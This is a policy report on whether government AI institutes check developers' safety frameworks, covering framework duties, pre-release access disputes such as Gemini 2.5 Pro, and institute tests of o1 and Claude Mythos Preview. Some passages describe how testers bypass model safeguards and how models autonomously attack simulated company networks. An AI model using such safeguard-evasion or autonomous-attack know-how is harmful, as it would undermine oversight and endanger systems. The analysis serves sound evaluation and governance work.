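# Government AI institutes as partial checks on developers' safety frameworks

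## What safety frameworks promise and what government institutes test

Companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, publish safety frameworks, which are policies in which they promise to test their models for certain dangerous abilities and to take precautions when they find them. Since November 2023, several governments have set up institutes that test some of the same models, often before their public release. The first framework and the first institute appeared within months of each other, and both dealt with much the same dangers: help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and loss of human control over AI systems. Whether the institutes check that companies keep their promises depends on what the companies have promised and what the testers do with the models.

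### What a safety framework contains

In a safety framework, a developer usually picks a few catastrophic risks and defines a capability threshold for each, which is the level of a dangerous ability at which stronger protections are required. The developer commits to testing its models against these thresholds and states what must be in place before it releases a model that crosses one.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In cybersecurity, a model is at the "High" level if, for example, it can automate a whole cyber operation against reasonably well defended targets. The framework then requires OpenAI to have safeguards against misuse in place before it releases the model. A model at the "Critical" level can, with the right tools, find and exploit unknown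 flaws in many well-protected systems without human involvement, and the framework requires safeguards while the model is still in development. The whole framework is limited to severe harms, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July 2026, includes a threshold for automated research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The threshold also counts as crossed if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is a plausible cause. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets thresholds called Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without further protections may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The company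 runs "early warning evaluations" intended to give warning before a model reaches these levels.

Anthropic describes its policy as voluntary, and the other developers' frameworks are voluntary too, though lawmakers have since borrowed from them. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to explain how its practices line up with Californian and European rules, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the base.

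The frameworks also change, sometimes quickly. Anthropic's changelog lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them from 2026. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" its framework, which Axios described as a rewrite in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Checking whether a company followed its framework therefore requires first establishing which version was in force at the time.

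### Seven framework duties

The promises in safety frameworks amount to seven duties. A developer can break each one in a different way, and each breach leaves a different kind of evidence.

| Framework duty | What the developer promises | Evidence that would show a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | To run the promised tests on the right model versions and on time | Test logs with dates and version numbers, set against the release date |
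| Threshold judgement | To judge correctly whether a model has reached a capability threshold | Results above the threshold that the developer's reviewers ignored or dismissed without good grounds |
| Safeguards | To have protections that work | Attacks that get past them reliably; internal measurements of their failure |
| Security | To keep the model's weights from theft | Audit findings, access logs, a theft |
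| Internal review | To follow the promised steps of review and sign-off | Reports, minutes and approvals that are missing or bear a date after the release |
| Holding back | To delay or stop when the conditions for going on are not met | Training and release records from after the point at which work should have stopped |
| Publication | To publish what it promised to publish | A missing, late or incomplete report |

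Testing depends heavily on using "the right model versions", because developers save a model many times during training, and a saved version, or checkpoint, can behave differently from the one that customers later get. OpenAI promises to run automated tests on every covered model before deployment, using the model's highest settings, the best available supporting software and a variant that hardly ever refuses. This commitment covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, important agents that only its own staff use, and significant changes to an existing model, such as letting customers train it further.

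A breach of a safety framework can be small and invisible to outsiders. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its own policy, and the findings are still on its page of policy updates (Anthropic 2026). One round of evaluations had finished three days after the promised three-month interval ended. Some tests had also left out basic elicitation techniques, which draw out a model's full ability, such as best-of-N, where testers take several answers and keep the best. Anthropic judged the risk minimal and lengthened the interval to six months. Testing the model could not have revealed the three-day delay. The public knows about it because Anthropic checked its own records and published what it found.

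Threshold judgements are hard to check because the frameworks' wording leaves developers discretion. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance, but its final decision rests on "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". OpenAI can therefore conclude, within its own rules, that a model has not reached a capability threshold even if it scores above the indicative one. This latitude is convenient for the company, but it also reflects how hard the judgements are. When Anthropic decided in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold for AI research then in force, it admitted that confident answers were getting harder to reach and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. An outside test result that contradicts the developer's is good evidence that the developer judged wrongly, but weaker evidence that it broke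 a promise, since it may have judged honestly on poorer data. Telling the two apart requires knowing what evidence the developer's reviewers saw.

Safeguards are the refusals, filters and monitoring that keep people from using a model's dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk, the standard OpenAI's safeguards must meet. The framework gives example measures, such as the time it takes to close a known jailbreak (a trick that gets a model past its refusals) or the number of accounts an attacker can open without detection, but OpenAI warns readers not to treat them as a checklist. Anthropic is more definite on one point, promising filters at least as robust as the first version of its Constitutional Classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. A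 single jailbreak would not breach either company's promise, but a series of easy, repeatable ones might, and outside testers are well placed to find them.

Government institutes are badly placed to learn anything about the security of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies them can run the model with no safeguards at all. For models at the High level, OpenAI promises measures including multi-factor authentication, regular review of who had access, staff on call around the clock and third-party audits. None of these can be detected from the model's answers. A theft can also fall outside a developer's security standard. In May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote so that its standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders, where it had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders under the control of a state.

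Internal review differs considerably between the two companies. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reads the test reports and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate then decides. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. The framework also allows the leadership to decide without the group, so the group's absence would not clearly breach it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report, the company's periodic assessment of the dangers of its models. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that rival models pose anyway, the board must also approve, as must the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with a say in who sits on the board. Only dated internal documents would show whether any of these steps happened in the promised order.

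The commitment to pause or delay has changed most over time. According to GovAI, Anthropic committed in its first policy to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level of capability. The commitment has been more conditional since the policy was rewritten in February 2026. In version 3.4, Anthropic commits to delay as needed in one scenario, where it has or will soon have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It would delay until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, but the commitment lapses if it comes to believe that it no longer has a significant lead. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but does not commit to doing so.

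OpenAI's rule is stricter at the top. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. As an exception, if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided it says so publicly, does not meaningfully raise the overall risk and stays more protective than the other company. These clauses became relevant in practice on 1 September 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) named Astra as the first model the company places at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had reported a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models. Records of what its computers were doing in those weeks would confirm the pause, but outsiders have only the announcement.

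Publication is the duty that the public can partly check. For major deployments, OpenAI promises to disclose the scope of its testing, the results in each tracked field and its reasons for releasing the model. Much of this appears in a system card, the report that a developer publishes with a new model. Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months and says it will disclose the existence of each redaction. Readers can notice when a report is missing, but they cannot tell that a published report omits an awkward result unless they have already seen that result.

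### The British and American institutes

The UK government announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of the international AI safety summit it hosted that month, and built it on the earlier Frontier AI Taskforce. It created the institute partly because most tests of the most advanced models took place inside the companies that made them and, according to the government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), governments and other outsiders could not verify the results.

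In the same document, the government wrote, "The Institute is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation". It added that testing would not aim to designate any AI system as "safe", and that the Institute would "not hold responsibility for any release decisions". Its possible research projects included methods to verify compliance with the regulatory frameworks of the UK or other countries, but that passage does not mention companies' own safety frameworks.

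The body became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) on 14 February 2025. It is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and no Act of Parliament gives it the right to demand access to a model. It reports £66 million in funding per financial year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing resources. Several of its leaders came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It also reports access to leading models before release and "privileged access" to how companies develop them, which it owes to its working relations with those companies.

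The American institute dates from the same month. The Department of Commerce placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards, which has no regulatory power over AI companies. Its job was to carry out parts of President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, and it began without a statute of its own. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in the 2024 budget, a small fraction of what its British counterpart now receives. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the institute continued to operate. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and made it the industry's main government contact for testing. It tests commercial models under voluntary agreements. It signed the first of these with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and others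 in 2026.

Other countries followed the same pattern, mostly on a smaller scale. Japan opened an institute in February 2024, Singapore gave the role to a research centre at Nanyang Technological University, and South Korea and Canada set up theirs in November 2024. (The Canadian AI Safety Institute also has the initials CAISI.) These bodies belong to an international network that first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members run joint exercises to make their test methods comparable. In December 2025 the network changed its name to refer to measurement, evaluation and science, dropping the word "safety".

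### How an institute tests a model

An institute cannot compel a developer to submit to a test, so each test begins with an agreement. The British institute's founding paper provides for channels of information "on a voluntary basis". OpenAI's promise is also weak. The company undertakes to have third parties evaluate a model's dangerous capabilities only if it deems that the release warrants deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible". The clause does not mention government institutes. The institute and the developer must agree on what the testers will receive, when they will receive it, and what they must keep confidential.

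The developer then delivers the model, usually by giving remote access to a checkpoint rather than a copy of the weights. It may also provide a version without safeguards, a view of the model's written reasoning, or documents on how the safeguards work. The testing window between delivery and release is often short. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of its methods from before its change of name, describes rigorous testing to tight timelines as a key challenge. At that time the institute concentrated on systems likely to match or surpass the best existing ones, and used the computing power spent on training as one sign of which systems would do so. It acknowledged that this approach could miss other systems that may pose risk.

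Next the testers choose their tasks. The British institute worked in four areas: misuse (chiefly chemical, biological and cyber), effects on individuals and society, systems that act autonomously, and the strength of safeguards. Ideally each task represents a step on a specific path to harm. Often it can only be a proxy, since nobody can safely test whether a model would help to kill people on a large scale. The institute also found that a model's performance can vary greatly from one branch of cybersecurity to another, so a low score in one branch alone does not show how much the model might help an attacker overall.

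The next step is elicitation, in which testers try to draw out everything a model can do. A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability or because the testers asked badly. To reduce the second risk, testers vary the instructions, adjust settings, train the model further on similar tasks, bypass its safeguards, and add software that lets it use tools or try again. They practise on different tasks from the ones they score, because otherwise the results would overstate the model's ability. Even so, the AI Security Institute wrote that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to match what a well-motivated attacker might get out of a system. OpenAI takes a similar view of its own tests and treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on a model's ability.

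The runs themselves range from the cheap to the laborious. The British institute described three tiers, which it called an ideal still in progress:

| Tier | Methods | Time for the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated question sets and tasks across many areas | A few days; one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting |
| Standard | Elicitation by hand, new attack strategies, some work by outside experts | One to two weeks |
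| Elevated | Full expert probing, possibly studies that compare people working with and without the model | Several weeks |

A worrying result at one tier triggers testing at the next. In cybersecurity, testers often use "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to find a piece of text hidden in a target computer system. A program can score these automatically. For open questions, another AI model grades the answers against criteria written by experts, and testers calibrate that model against human graders' scores. All results need a baseline from people or earlier models, because a score of 40 per cent means little on its own. The institute did not yet know how reliably a clean result at the light tier predicts a clean result at higher tiers, which matters when there is time only for the light tier.

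Finally, the testers report to the developer. They may describe particular attacks that got through, so that the company can repair its safeguards before release. Whether to inform the public is a separate decision. The UK government wrote that the Institute would "appropriately share its findings" with policymakers, regulators, companies, foreign partners and the public, which leaves the Institute considerable discretion. In some cases an institute has published its own report. In others, outsiders see nothing or only a few lines in the developer's system card.

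### Measuring, advising and compliance checking

During a visit, government testers can do three things that are easily confused: measure a model, advise its developer, and check whether the developer followed its safety framework. If they find that the model completes a simulated attack on a company network in three runs out of ten, they have measured it. If they then tell the developer that a certain wording gets past its filter, and the developer fixes the filter, they have advised the developer. They can do both without learning whether the company tested the version it was about to release, whether its safety group saw the results in time, or whether anyone signed the approval that the framework requires.

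Compliance checking compares what a developer did with what it promised in its framework, using enough evidence to find any breach. It requires the text in force on the relevant date, a record of the company's conduct, and someone who is free to conclude that the conduct did not match the text. Its results can differ sharply from those of measurement. A company that tests the wrong checkpoint has broken a promise even if the model turns out to be harmless. A company can also keep every promise and still release something dangerous because the promises were weak.

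Britain's AI Security Institute emphasizes the first two activities when it describes its work. It calls itself a "constructive partner" to developers and says that its collaborations let it support their safety decisions. It also claims to independently verify what companies say about the capabilities and safety of their models. This is closer to compliance checking, since companies make such a claim when they judge that a model is below a threshold. But the institute considered the science too immature for its tests to certify that a system is safe. Claims about a model also differ from claims about how a company behaved.

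The frameworks leave compliance checking mainly to the companies themselves. OpenAI's employees can report suspected violations through an internal channel, and OpenAI promises to investigate. Anthropic has a similar channel but goes further. It will have outside experts review its Risk Reports, although this is required only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it, or if a report covers highly capable models and important information has been redacted. About once a year, it will also commission a third party to assess whether it kept to the main procedural commitments in its policy. That assessment fits the definition of compliance checking better than anything in the British institute's description of its own work. However, it covers only procedure, not whether the outcomes were good, and Anthropic commissions the reviewer.

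## Gemini 2.5 Pro and the promise of access before release

A government institute can influence a model's release only if the developer gives it access to the model beforehand. British ministers have claimed since 2023 that the leading developers agreed to do this, and in August 2025 a group of parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking that commitment with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The accusation is hard to judge because the documents the companies agreed to are weaker than the speeches and press releases about them.

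### What the companies agreed to

The most direct promise of access for British testers comes from a prime minister rather than a company. In June 2023, Rishi Sunak announced in his *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023) that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had committed to give "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. He did not mention release dates, and a company could give priority access to a model already on sale. A week later, The Next Web reported in *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) that it was still unclear what the companies had pledged to share.

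In July 2023, seven AI companies, including Google, made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. In the announcement, reproduced by the think tank CNAS (2023), they promised internal and external security testing of their systems "before their release". The full commitments, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), are longer and less definite. For all major public releases within their scope, the companies agreed to develop a programme of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find dangerous behaviour, and to draw on "independent domain experts" for it. They did not agree to let a government do the testing. Under a separate commitment on sharing information about risks, they agreed to engage with governments "as appropriate". They also promised to publish a report on each significant new model, with its safety evaluations and the results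 of adversarial testing, but they set no deadline.

The government made much larger claims after the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that November. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) announced "a landmark agreement" between governments and companies to test new models together "before they are released". He also welcomed the companies' agreement to deepen Britain's "privileged access" to their models. In the UK government's press release *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, he called the agreement "historic".

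These claims are based on a chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), which lists Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and xAI among the participants. The participants acknowledged that developers and governments should test models both before and after deployment. But almost all the specific plans in the statement are governments' plans to build up their own testing capacity, share results and work towards common standards. No company promised to hand over a model. Governments also recognised a role in ensuring that outsiders evaluate models "developed within their countries", which for most of the leading models meant the United States, not Britain. The heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both welcomed the new British institute in the press release, but neither promised to give it a model.

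Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and others joined later. The full text, archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits signatories to assessing a model's risks before they deploy it. In doing so, they "should also consider results from internal and external evaluations as appropriate". The text lists independent evaluators and home governments as examples of who might carry out the external evaluations. A signatory could decide that no external evaluation is appropriate and still comply with this wording.

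In paragraph VII, companies agree to publish how they carry out the commitments, unless doing so would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. In paragraph VIII, they agree to explain "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" take part in assessing the risks of their models. The words "if at all" allow a company that involves no government to comply by saying so.

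The Seoul text also defines a company's home government as that of the country where it has its headquarters. This leaves Google's home government slightly unclear, because the commitments list the signatory as Google, an American company, while the UK government's summit press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, lists "Google / Google DeepMind", and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. For Zhipu.ai, the only Chinese company among the original sixteen, the home government is China's.

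None of the three texts promises governments access to models before release, so anyone who accuses a developer of breaking such a promise has to rely on Sunak's account of what the companies told him.

### Who gave access in the first year

By spring 2024, less than six months after Bletchley, Politico reported that most of the companies it had looked at had not given the British institute early access to their models. According to a summary of the story in the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, Google DeepMind had given the institute access before deployment, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Anthropic had released Claude 3, which the newsletter called the most powerful model then available to the public, without giving the institute a chance to test it first.

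The companies' replies differed. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Meta's spokesperson argued that, as an American company, Meta should have to comply only with American regulations. Others at the companies mentioned the risks of leaking trade secrets and slowing releases.

Meta's answer sounds evasive compared with Sunak's speech, but it fits the Bletchley statement rather well, since the statement gives governments a role in testing models developed in their own countries. Still, the practical case for early access was especially strong for Meta because its latest model at the time, Llama 3, was open source, as its president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, pointed out in the British government's press release from Seoul. A developer cannot take back model weights that people have already downloaded, so testers'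 advice after release comes too late for those copies.

Some readers of the newsletter doubted that the companies had promised anything. One suspected that the supposed agreement was just the Bletchley session on testing, which contained no specific commitments. Another thought a verbal agreement likely, because the companies had not denied one when Politico asked, but accepted that the companies had broken no specific written commitment. Their failure to deny it is weak evidence, because a company might prefer complaining about practicalities to contradicting a prime minister in public.

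Members of Parliament treated the agreement as real. In May 2024 the House of Commons science committee said it was "concerned" by suggestions that the institute had been unable to test unreleased models, according to Computer Weekly. If true, the committee wrote, this would undermine the institute's mission and its ability to increase public trust. It asked the government to confirm which models the institute had tested. It also wanted the next government to name any developers that had refused early access "in contravention of the agreement" at Bletchley, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*. The published Bletchley statement contains no term that such a refusal would breach.

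### The release of Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google therefore had a better record than its rivals when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025. It advertised the model as its most capable yet, leading common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", and published no safety report with it. Most of the dates below come from an August 2025 TIME article.

Within days, Google had rolled the model out to all of its free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions. On 3 April, Tulsee Doshi, head of product for Gemini, told the news site TechCrunch that the report was missing because the release was "experimental". She said Google had already run safety tests and would publish a model card (its name for a system card) when the model went into full production. Less than a week later, Fortune (2025) reported that critics saw the missing report as violating Google's commitments to the White House and at Seoul.

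The eight-page model card appeared 22 days after the release and had only a brief section on safety tests. On 28 April, 34 days after the release, Google added a 17-page document with details of specific evaluations. Google concluded that the model had made "significant" but not yet dangerous progress in areas including hacking. The document mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them, so readers could not tell whether any government had tested the model.

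That remained unclear until the end of August, when PauseAI, a campaign group that wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI, published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind. About 60 parliamentarians had signed it, among them the former defence secretary Des Browne and the digital rights campaigner Beeban Kidron. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, and TIME both gave the number as 60; the published letter now lists 63, including members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The signatories complained of a "troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" in PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025). They made three demands:

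- Google DeepMind should count a model as deployed once the public can use it.
- It should publish a timetable for its safety reports on future models.
- For each release, it should name the government agencies and other outsiders that tested the model, and give the exact dates of their testing.

Google DeepMind told TIME that it was keeping its public commitments, including those from Seoul. A spokesperson wrote that its models, including Gemini 2.5, had undergone "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". The company named three of the other testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It also said that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with UK AISI only after the release on 25 March. TIME did not report how long after, or when the other three did their testing.

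The spokesperson described these checks as "part of our development process". If the March release was experimental, as Doshi had argued, development was still going on and a test in April could count as part of it. But the public was already using the model before any British official could warn Google about it.

### A broken promise or a loose one

The case against Google rests partly on its having given UK AISI early access before, so it knew how to arrange this and what the government expected. It then released its most capable model to the public before UK AISI had seen it. If Sunak described the companies' promises correctly, Google appears to have broken one, although even his June 2023 wording, "early or priority access", would allow a company to give UK AISI a model late but ahead of other outside researchers.

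The written commitments support the accusation more strongly on publication than on access. The White House reporting pledge covered models more powerful overall than the "current industry frontier", and it listed GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the existing models. It is unclear whether "current" meant July 2023 or the date of each new release, but Gemini 2.5 Pro seems to fall within the pledge either way, since Google claimed that it led the benchmarks. Google owed a report on the model and did not have one ready when people started using it.

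Calling the release experimental is a poor excuse for this. Doshi described a limited release to gather feedback before the production launch, yet the company had just opened the model to all its free users, saying it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap". A developer that can choose when deployment begins can put off every duty that depends on deployment by continuing to call a release experimental, so the parliamentarians were right to make the definition of deployment their first demand.

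Google's defence is that it did everything the texts literally require, only later than its critics wanted. It claims to have tested the model itself before release, as the Seoul commitments ask. It published a report, and the White House pledge sets no deadline. It did not have to give UK AISI anything, because the Seoul text leaves outside evaluations to the company's judgement. The clause on sharing unpublished information refers to home governments or a body they appoint, which for Google, an American company, points to the US government.

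The letter makes the Seoul promise sound firmer than it is. Its first bullet point joins two phrases, "before deploying" and "independent third-party evaluators", from different sentences of the commitments. The first sentence is about the company's own risk assessment, and the second is about results the company should consider. The letter keeps the qualification "as appropriate". PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest*, the invitation to a protest outside Google DeepMind's office, omits it and says Google pledged to test its models with independent evaluators before release, so someone who read only the invitation would think Google had clearly broken its promise.

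Google is most open to criticism under Paragraph VIII. The company was supposed to explain how governments were involved, if they were, and for five months it did not. It had failed to address a journalist's question about government testing, and it eventually answered in a statement to a magazine, not in the model card. Still, the paragraph sets no deadline for the explanation and does not clearly require one for every model, so Google could argue that a general description of how it works with outside testers would be enough.

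Google's promise of access was loosely worded, and Google kept it only in a loose sense. Its disclosure fell well short of what the Seoul commitments were meant to achieve, and probably short of what paragraph VIII requires, although the wording leaves Google room to disagree. Other companies were also late with their safety reports. OpenAI released its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and published the safety report 22 days late. xAI had still not published one for its Grok 4 model by the time of the letter, about seven weeks after the launch.

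The letter concerned the Seoul commitments, not Google DeepMind's own safety framework, so even a clear breach of the commitments would not have shown that the company broke its framework. UK AISI's tests could not settle the dispute, which depended on when the institute received the model. The institute must have known that date, but the public learnt even the rough order of events from Google.

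### The record up to summer 2026

The government had a chance to complete the record for other developers but for some time declined, though its ministers were willing to give totals. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament in October 2025, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2025), said that UK AISI had tested over 30 models since November 2023. The institute tests models before and after deployment, so one cannot tell from the total how many it had in time to affect a release.

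A parliamentary question in January 2026 assumed that Google DeepMind had given UK AISI early access to Gemini 3, a successor to the disputed model, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on the models being tested. He gave the same reply in March to a question about UK AISI's assessment of xAI's Grok, citing "commercial and security sensitivities".

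Four months later, on 8 July 2026, he was more forthcoming as a witness before the Commons Business and Trade Committee (*Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that he told the committee UK AISI was receiving access before deployment to recent core frontier models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. Two of these companies were on the list he had refused to discuss in January. Commercial and security concerns had evidently not made it impossible to publish the fact that UK AISI had access.

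In May 2026, Microsoft, xAI and Google DeepMind reached agreements with CAISI that cover evaluations before deployment, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. Microsoft announced a similar agreement with UK AISI at the same time. These agreements make early testing possible, but they are not evidence that developers gave testers a particular model before release.

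The table gives the evidence on access for UK AISI.

| Developer | Evidence on access before release | Source |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No early access by spring 2024; early access to recent core models by July 2026 | Center for AI Safety; eWEEK |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 released without a testing window in 2024; early access to recent core models by July 2026 | Center for AI Safety; eWEEK |
| Google | Early access by spring 2024; Gemini 2.5 Pro shared only after release in 2025; early access to recent core models by July 2026 | Center for AI Safety; TIME; eWEEK |
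| Microsoft | Testing agreement announced in May 2026, with no model named | Fox Business |
| Meta | No early access by spring 2024; government declined to comment in January 2026 | Center for AI Safety; Narayan |
| xAI | Government declined to comment in January and March 2026 | Narayan; Narayan |
| Chinese developers | Zhipu.ai signed the Seoul commitments; no Chinese company among the three that Narayan named in July 2026 | AGORA; eWEEK |

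Narayan named the same three companies that Sunak had named in June 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic had moved from giving no early access in spring 2024 to giving it for their recent core models, though no law required it. So Politico's account does not describe these companies today, and the voluntary system has worked better than its critics expected in 2024.

However, the system has worked only while each company cooperated, and Narayan's statement is a summary by a minister with an interest in defending it. The statement may not cover smaller models or later updates, and it describes the situation in July, before the British testers did not get access to Claude Mythos 5.1 that September. The public knows less about Meta and xAI. Both took part in the Bletchley session and signed the Seoul commitments, but the government's refusal to comment doesn't show whether they gave UK AISI every model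 early or none at all.

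## OpenAI o1 and Claude Mythos Preview: testing time, model version and number of runs

When a developer gives a government institute access before release, the institute can test one saved version of the model, for a limited time and with a limited number of runs per test. These limits affected the first joint results from the British and American institutes, published in late 2024. They mattered more in spring 2026, when UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that could take over a simulated company network without human help.

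### The joint tests of late 2024

On 19 November 2024, the two institutes published results for an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, four weeks after its release. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) reports that this was the first time they had shared results of parallel testing before a release. In December they reported on OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering and released on 5 December. CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) at the time.

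The institutes ran separate tests and compared methods and findings. The tests covered biology, cybersecurity, and software and AI development, and the institutes gave the developers their initial findings before release. For Claude, they also tried to get past the safeguards and mostly succeeded. They published no such test of o1, and the version they tested lacked some of the protections planned for release. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* lists the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health among the agencies that lent experts to the American institute. UK AISI withheld its biology findings for both models.

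The testers spent much of their time making the tests work. They first ran trial versions on a separate set of tasks, checked the results for technical faults, and adjusted the instructions and software before running the full set. With o1, some faults remained after the full run, so they went back to the trial tasks and ran everything again.

The table shows the main scores outside biology. The institutes compared Claude with its own earlier version and two OpenAI models, o1-preview and GPT-4o. For o1, they added the upgraded Claude to the comparison models. In the three hacking rows, a model gets credit for a task if it succeeds in at least one of ten attempts.

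| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges (US AISI) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking tasks at the level of a technical person without security training (UK AISI) | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Hacking tasks at the level of one to three years' security work (UK AISI) | 36% | 29% | 36% or 46% | 46% |
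| Improving machine-learning models (US AISI) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK AISI) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK AISI) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

NIST concluded that o1 was largely on a par with existing models, except in cryptography, where it solved three challenges that no other model had solved. US AISI tested biology with multiple-choice questions about practical research. When Claude could use software for handling genetic sequences, it did slightly better than human experts on questions about DNA and proteins. Both models did worse than the experts on questions about laboratory protocols and scientific figures.

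The upgraded Claude appears in both reports, first as the subject and then as a comparison model, so readers can see how much its scores changed between two exercises a month apart. On the harder British hacking tasks, it solved 36 per cent of 14 tasks in the first exercise and 46 per cent of 13 in the second, a difference of one task. On machine learning, its score fell from 57 to 49 per cent after US AISI changed the limits on how long a model could work. The institutes also gave two figures for o1 on the harder hacking tasks, 46 per cent in their summary and 36 per cent in the detailed results. NIST used the lower figure, although no whole number of the 13 tasks comes to 36 per cent.

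The institutes openly acknowledged these limits. In their report on Claude, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) told readers not to take the results as a sign that the model was safe or appropriate for release. They called the findings preliminary and the assessment partial, and expected users to find further ways to improve the model's performance and get past its safeguards. In the o1 report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) repeated most of these warnings. UK AISI added that it did not have time to assess the upper limit of o1's hacking abilities.

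The developers made little use of the results in their own documents. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) mentions that the institutes tested "a version of the o1 model" but omits the results. These became available 13 days after o1's release, so people deciding on release day whether to trust the model did not have them.

### Two versions of Claude Mythos Preview

By 2026, UK AISI had moved on from single hacking puzzles to simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges. In one, "The Last Ones", an attacker has to complete 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking full control of it. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

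In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Mythos Preview did not complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial control equipment, because it got stuck in the office-computer sections.

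A month later, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint Anthropic had given the institute completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The earlier checkpoint and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had each completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

The research organisation Epoch AI later concluded in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the weaker version was an early internal checkpoint. The stronger one was the version that Anthropic made available on 7 April to the companies in Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software. If that is right, UK AISI's April figures were for a weaker model than the one Anthropic's partners were already using.

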